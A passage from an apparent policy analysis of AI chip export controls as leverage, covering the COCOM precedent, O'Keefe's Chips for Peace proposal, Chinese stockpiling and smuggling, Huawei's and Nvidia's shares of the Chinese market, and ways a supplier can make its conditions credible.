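A recipient has less reason to change suppliers if every supplier insists on the same conditions, as most nuclear exporters do through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called COCOM. It slowed many sales but relied on each member to police its own companies. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg evaded the controls and sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

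*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a modern version of COCOM that could cover chips, cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. Such a group would have considerable power because the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain.

The United States has already begun to organise suppliers and buyers. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) describes how Israel and Qatar both joined Pax Silica, an American-led framework, within 48 hours in January 2026. Pax Silica promotes cooperation on the AI supply chain but does not bind its members to common conditions of sale. Chinese suppliers are outside the framework, so members that insist on strict terms could still lose customers to them.

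### Sharing AI in return for safety commitments

Under O'Keefe's wider plan, members would regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits of safe ones, and keep countries outside the agreement from undermining it, partly through export controls. The shared benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation. A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced AI hardware and software.

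*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also discusses sharing AI resources to attract countries that are not leading AI development. Under one proposal it describes, states would seek certification, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A country that joined would therefore gain trading partners as well as technology.

The form of the benefit determines how much leverage remains. O'Keefe warns that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the computing power and model weights it had received. His list of possible benefits also includes subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity and cash. If the group hosts the models and the reserved capacity, it can cut off access to both, but it cannot take back cash or training it has already provided.

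Hosted benefits therefore make conditions easier to enforce, but recipients may find them less attractive. A government that wants its own AI industry may prefer a small data centre to generous access to someone else's. O'Keefe says recipients should help design the benefits, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. One compromise is to provide hosted access first and hand over older models later, when similar ones are publicly available and a breach would do less extra harm.

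### How recipients protect themselves

A recipient that fears a cut-off can stockpile. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, did this with foreign components, including high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei used much of the stockpile in its 2025 chips and will use up the rest in 2026. The stockpile gave Huawei perhaps two years of extra production while Chinese memory makers expanded.

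Smugglers supply finished chips too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's total AI computing power through 2025. The full range is the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The holders of these chips made no promises to the United States in exchange for them.

Other buyers could turn to Huawei. It has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers and plans two new chips for 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admits it can't keep up with demand. Huawei would have to divert chips from Chinese customers to replace Nvidia's in a large Gulf data centre.

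Most national AI programmes outside China still depend on American chips. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer when it opened in Germany that September, runs on roughly 24,000 Nvidia processors. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have developed their own models, Falcon and ALLaM, but their largest planned data centres also rely on Nvidia chips.

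These programmes give governments control over their data and over who may use the machines. A foreign cloud company can no longer cut them off overnight. The governments still need to buy the next generation of chips, so a supplier's leverage takes effect over years instead of hours.

In a July 2025 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommends giving partners access to useful AI applications, which should reduce their demand for leading-edge computing of their own. This might satisfy a hospital system or a tax office, but it would do little for a defence ministry that needs to know its systems will work during a dispute with Washington.

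China has gone furthest in refusing technology that comes with conditions. Its regulators have questioned features that could track chips, and they limit purchases of the H200 even when the US government approves them. Tang and Tran link this to China's long-standing policy of reducing its reliance on US technology, because deep dependence would be expensive to undo later.

### Do sales create dependence?

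Supporters of wider sales argue that customers who build their work around American chips will keep buying them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before export controls shut it out, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report. In Huang's view, the controls gave the market to Huawei.

Nvidia's software makes its customers especially reluctant to leave. *Stack battles* (2026) explains that developers who switch to another chip may have to rewrite code, lose libraries tuned for Nvidia's hardware and accept uncertain performance. Amazon, Google and Meta design their own chips but still rely largely on Nvidia's software ecosystem. Huawei's alternative is less mature, and AsiaOne reports that Huawei's AI chip ecosystem has only 5,270 monthly active developers.

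Opponents reply that China is so short of computing power that its progress does not depend on whether Nvidia competes there. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that Huawei would produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027, even on generous assumptions. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, calls the chip shortage the greatest threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. On this view, each sale relieves the shortage for as long as the chips last.

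Newer estimates also put Huawei far behind. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. In an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cites a lower figure of 1–2% for 2026, but that comparison is with all American production.

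Huawei looks much stronger in sales figures. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and to 34% in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, down 44% from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, an increase about half the size of Nvidia's decrease.

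These numbers count chips regardless of computing power. The market research firm IDC collected them but did not say which Nvidia products they included, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026). Based on Epoch AI's average computing power per chip for the year, Huawei's 572,000 chips were equivalent to about 340,000 H100s. Nvidia's chips had about twice as much total computing power as Huawei's if they were all H200s, but about a third as much if they were all H20s, the weaker model designed for China.

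How easily a buyer can replace Nvidia chips also depends on the task. In *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (July 2026), Li reported that Chinese chips had passed half of the market but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. Tom's Hardware likewise found real competition in inference (running a finished model), but found that domestic chips fell short in training. A threat to withhold Nvidia chips would therefore worry a Chinese company that trains leading models more than one that only runs them.

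Neither side's argument fits all of this evidence. Nvidia's share fell while Washington was restricting its sales, so the decline does not prove that Chinese customers would have left anyway. But when Washington allowed H200 sales in 2026, Beijing held them back, which suggests that selling to China now will not restore the old dependence. The sales would also add a lot to China's computing power. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, and the H200 rule would let it buy nearly one million more.

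The case for selling is stronger in the Gulf and Europe. Buyers there have no domestic equivalent of Huawei, and Huawei has few chips to spare for them. They will probably still need American chips in three or four years, so the threat to withhold the next generation should remain effective for longer. But the sales still give buyers lasting capability, and a government that has already filled its data centres can wait longer before it needs more chips.

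The United States also has leverage further up the supply chain. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. China also still lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines. Refusing to supply these components and machines limits what China can build, whereas selling it finished chips provides computing power immediately. But this leverage affects only future production, so it doesn't help enforce promises about H200s already in China.

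### Can conditions weaken themselves?

Tang and Tran warn that controls may "compress the period of interdependence" that makes them effective, because a government that dislikes being monitored may spend more on domestic chips. Monitoring conditions could therefore make breaches easier to detect but weaken the supplier's threat to withhold supply.

The worked example shows when this would be a bad trade. After the first tranche, the four remaining tranches are worth 400 and leverage is 100. Suppose the supplier adds a monitoring condition that raises the chance of detecting a breach from 0.5 to 0.9. Leverage rises to 180 if the recipient does nothing. If the recipient responds by finding replacements for half of what the supplier could withhold, leverage falls to 90, and the supplier would have done better without the condition. The supplier breaks even if the recipient replaces about 44%.

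Monitoring probably explains only a small part of China's push for domestic chips. Beijing had wanted to make its own chips for years, and the American bans on ZTE and Huawei gave it much stronger reasons to do so than customer questionnaires did. Removing a few reporting duties from the H200 licences would probably not change its plans.

The warning is more useful for countries that would otherwise be content to buy American. CSIS predicted that countries facing caps under the diffusion rule might avoid both Washington and Beijing and build a modest AI industry together. They might also turn to openly published models, which the rule did not control. Washington abandoned the rule too soon to test this. Small countries cannot quickly build their own chips, so a light condition, such as a location check, is unlikely to push them to replace 44% of their supply.

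### Why a supplier should limit its own power

A recipient that trusts the supplier not to invent a breach or add demands later will find conditions easier to accept and have more reason to comply. In the worked example, leverage after the first tranche is 100 if the recipient can lose future deliveries only by breaching. If there is also a 50% chance that it will lose them for unrelated political reasons, leverage falls to 50, because half the time it would lose them even if it complied. That is less than the 60 it gains from a breach, so it no longer has enough reason to keep its promise.

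Medieval rulers had a similar problem with foreign merchants, who stayed away if they feared a ruler would rob them. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argue in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that this gave rulers a reason to encourage merchant guilds. A guild could organise a boycott if a ruler mistreated its members, which made the ruler's promise of safety credible. Trade increased after guilds formed, so rulers benefited from giving merchants more power.

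AI buyers could get similar protection by negotiating together or insisting on an independent panel to judge alleged breaches. O'Keefe wants his proposed export-control group to adopt procedures that restrain its more powerful members from acting alone. The United States might accept such limits because they would make it easier to persuade other countries to join.

Companies have begun to offer guarantees too. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its European cloud services. It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if necessary. The copies would give European customers some protection even if Microsoft lost in court, although running its cloud from a backup would be difficult.

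Such guarantees can also protect a recipient that deserves to be cut off. A spare supply of chips or a backup copy of the software works whether the breach is real or invented, much like India's reserve of nuclear fuel. A supplier could instead promise to continue deliveries until an independent panel rules on the alleged breach, with a short deadline. If the panel took six months, the recipient could keep receiving chips and serving a banned customer during that time.
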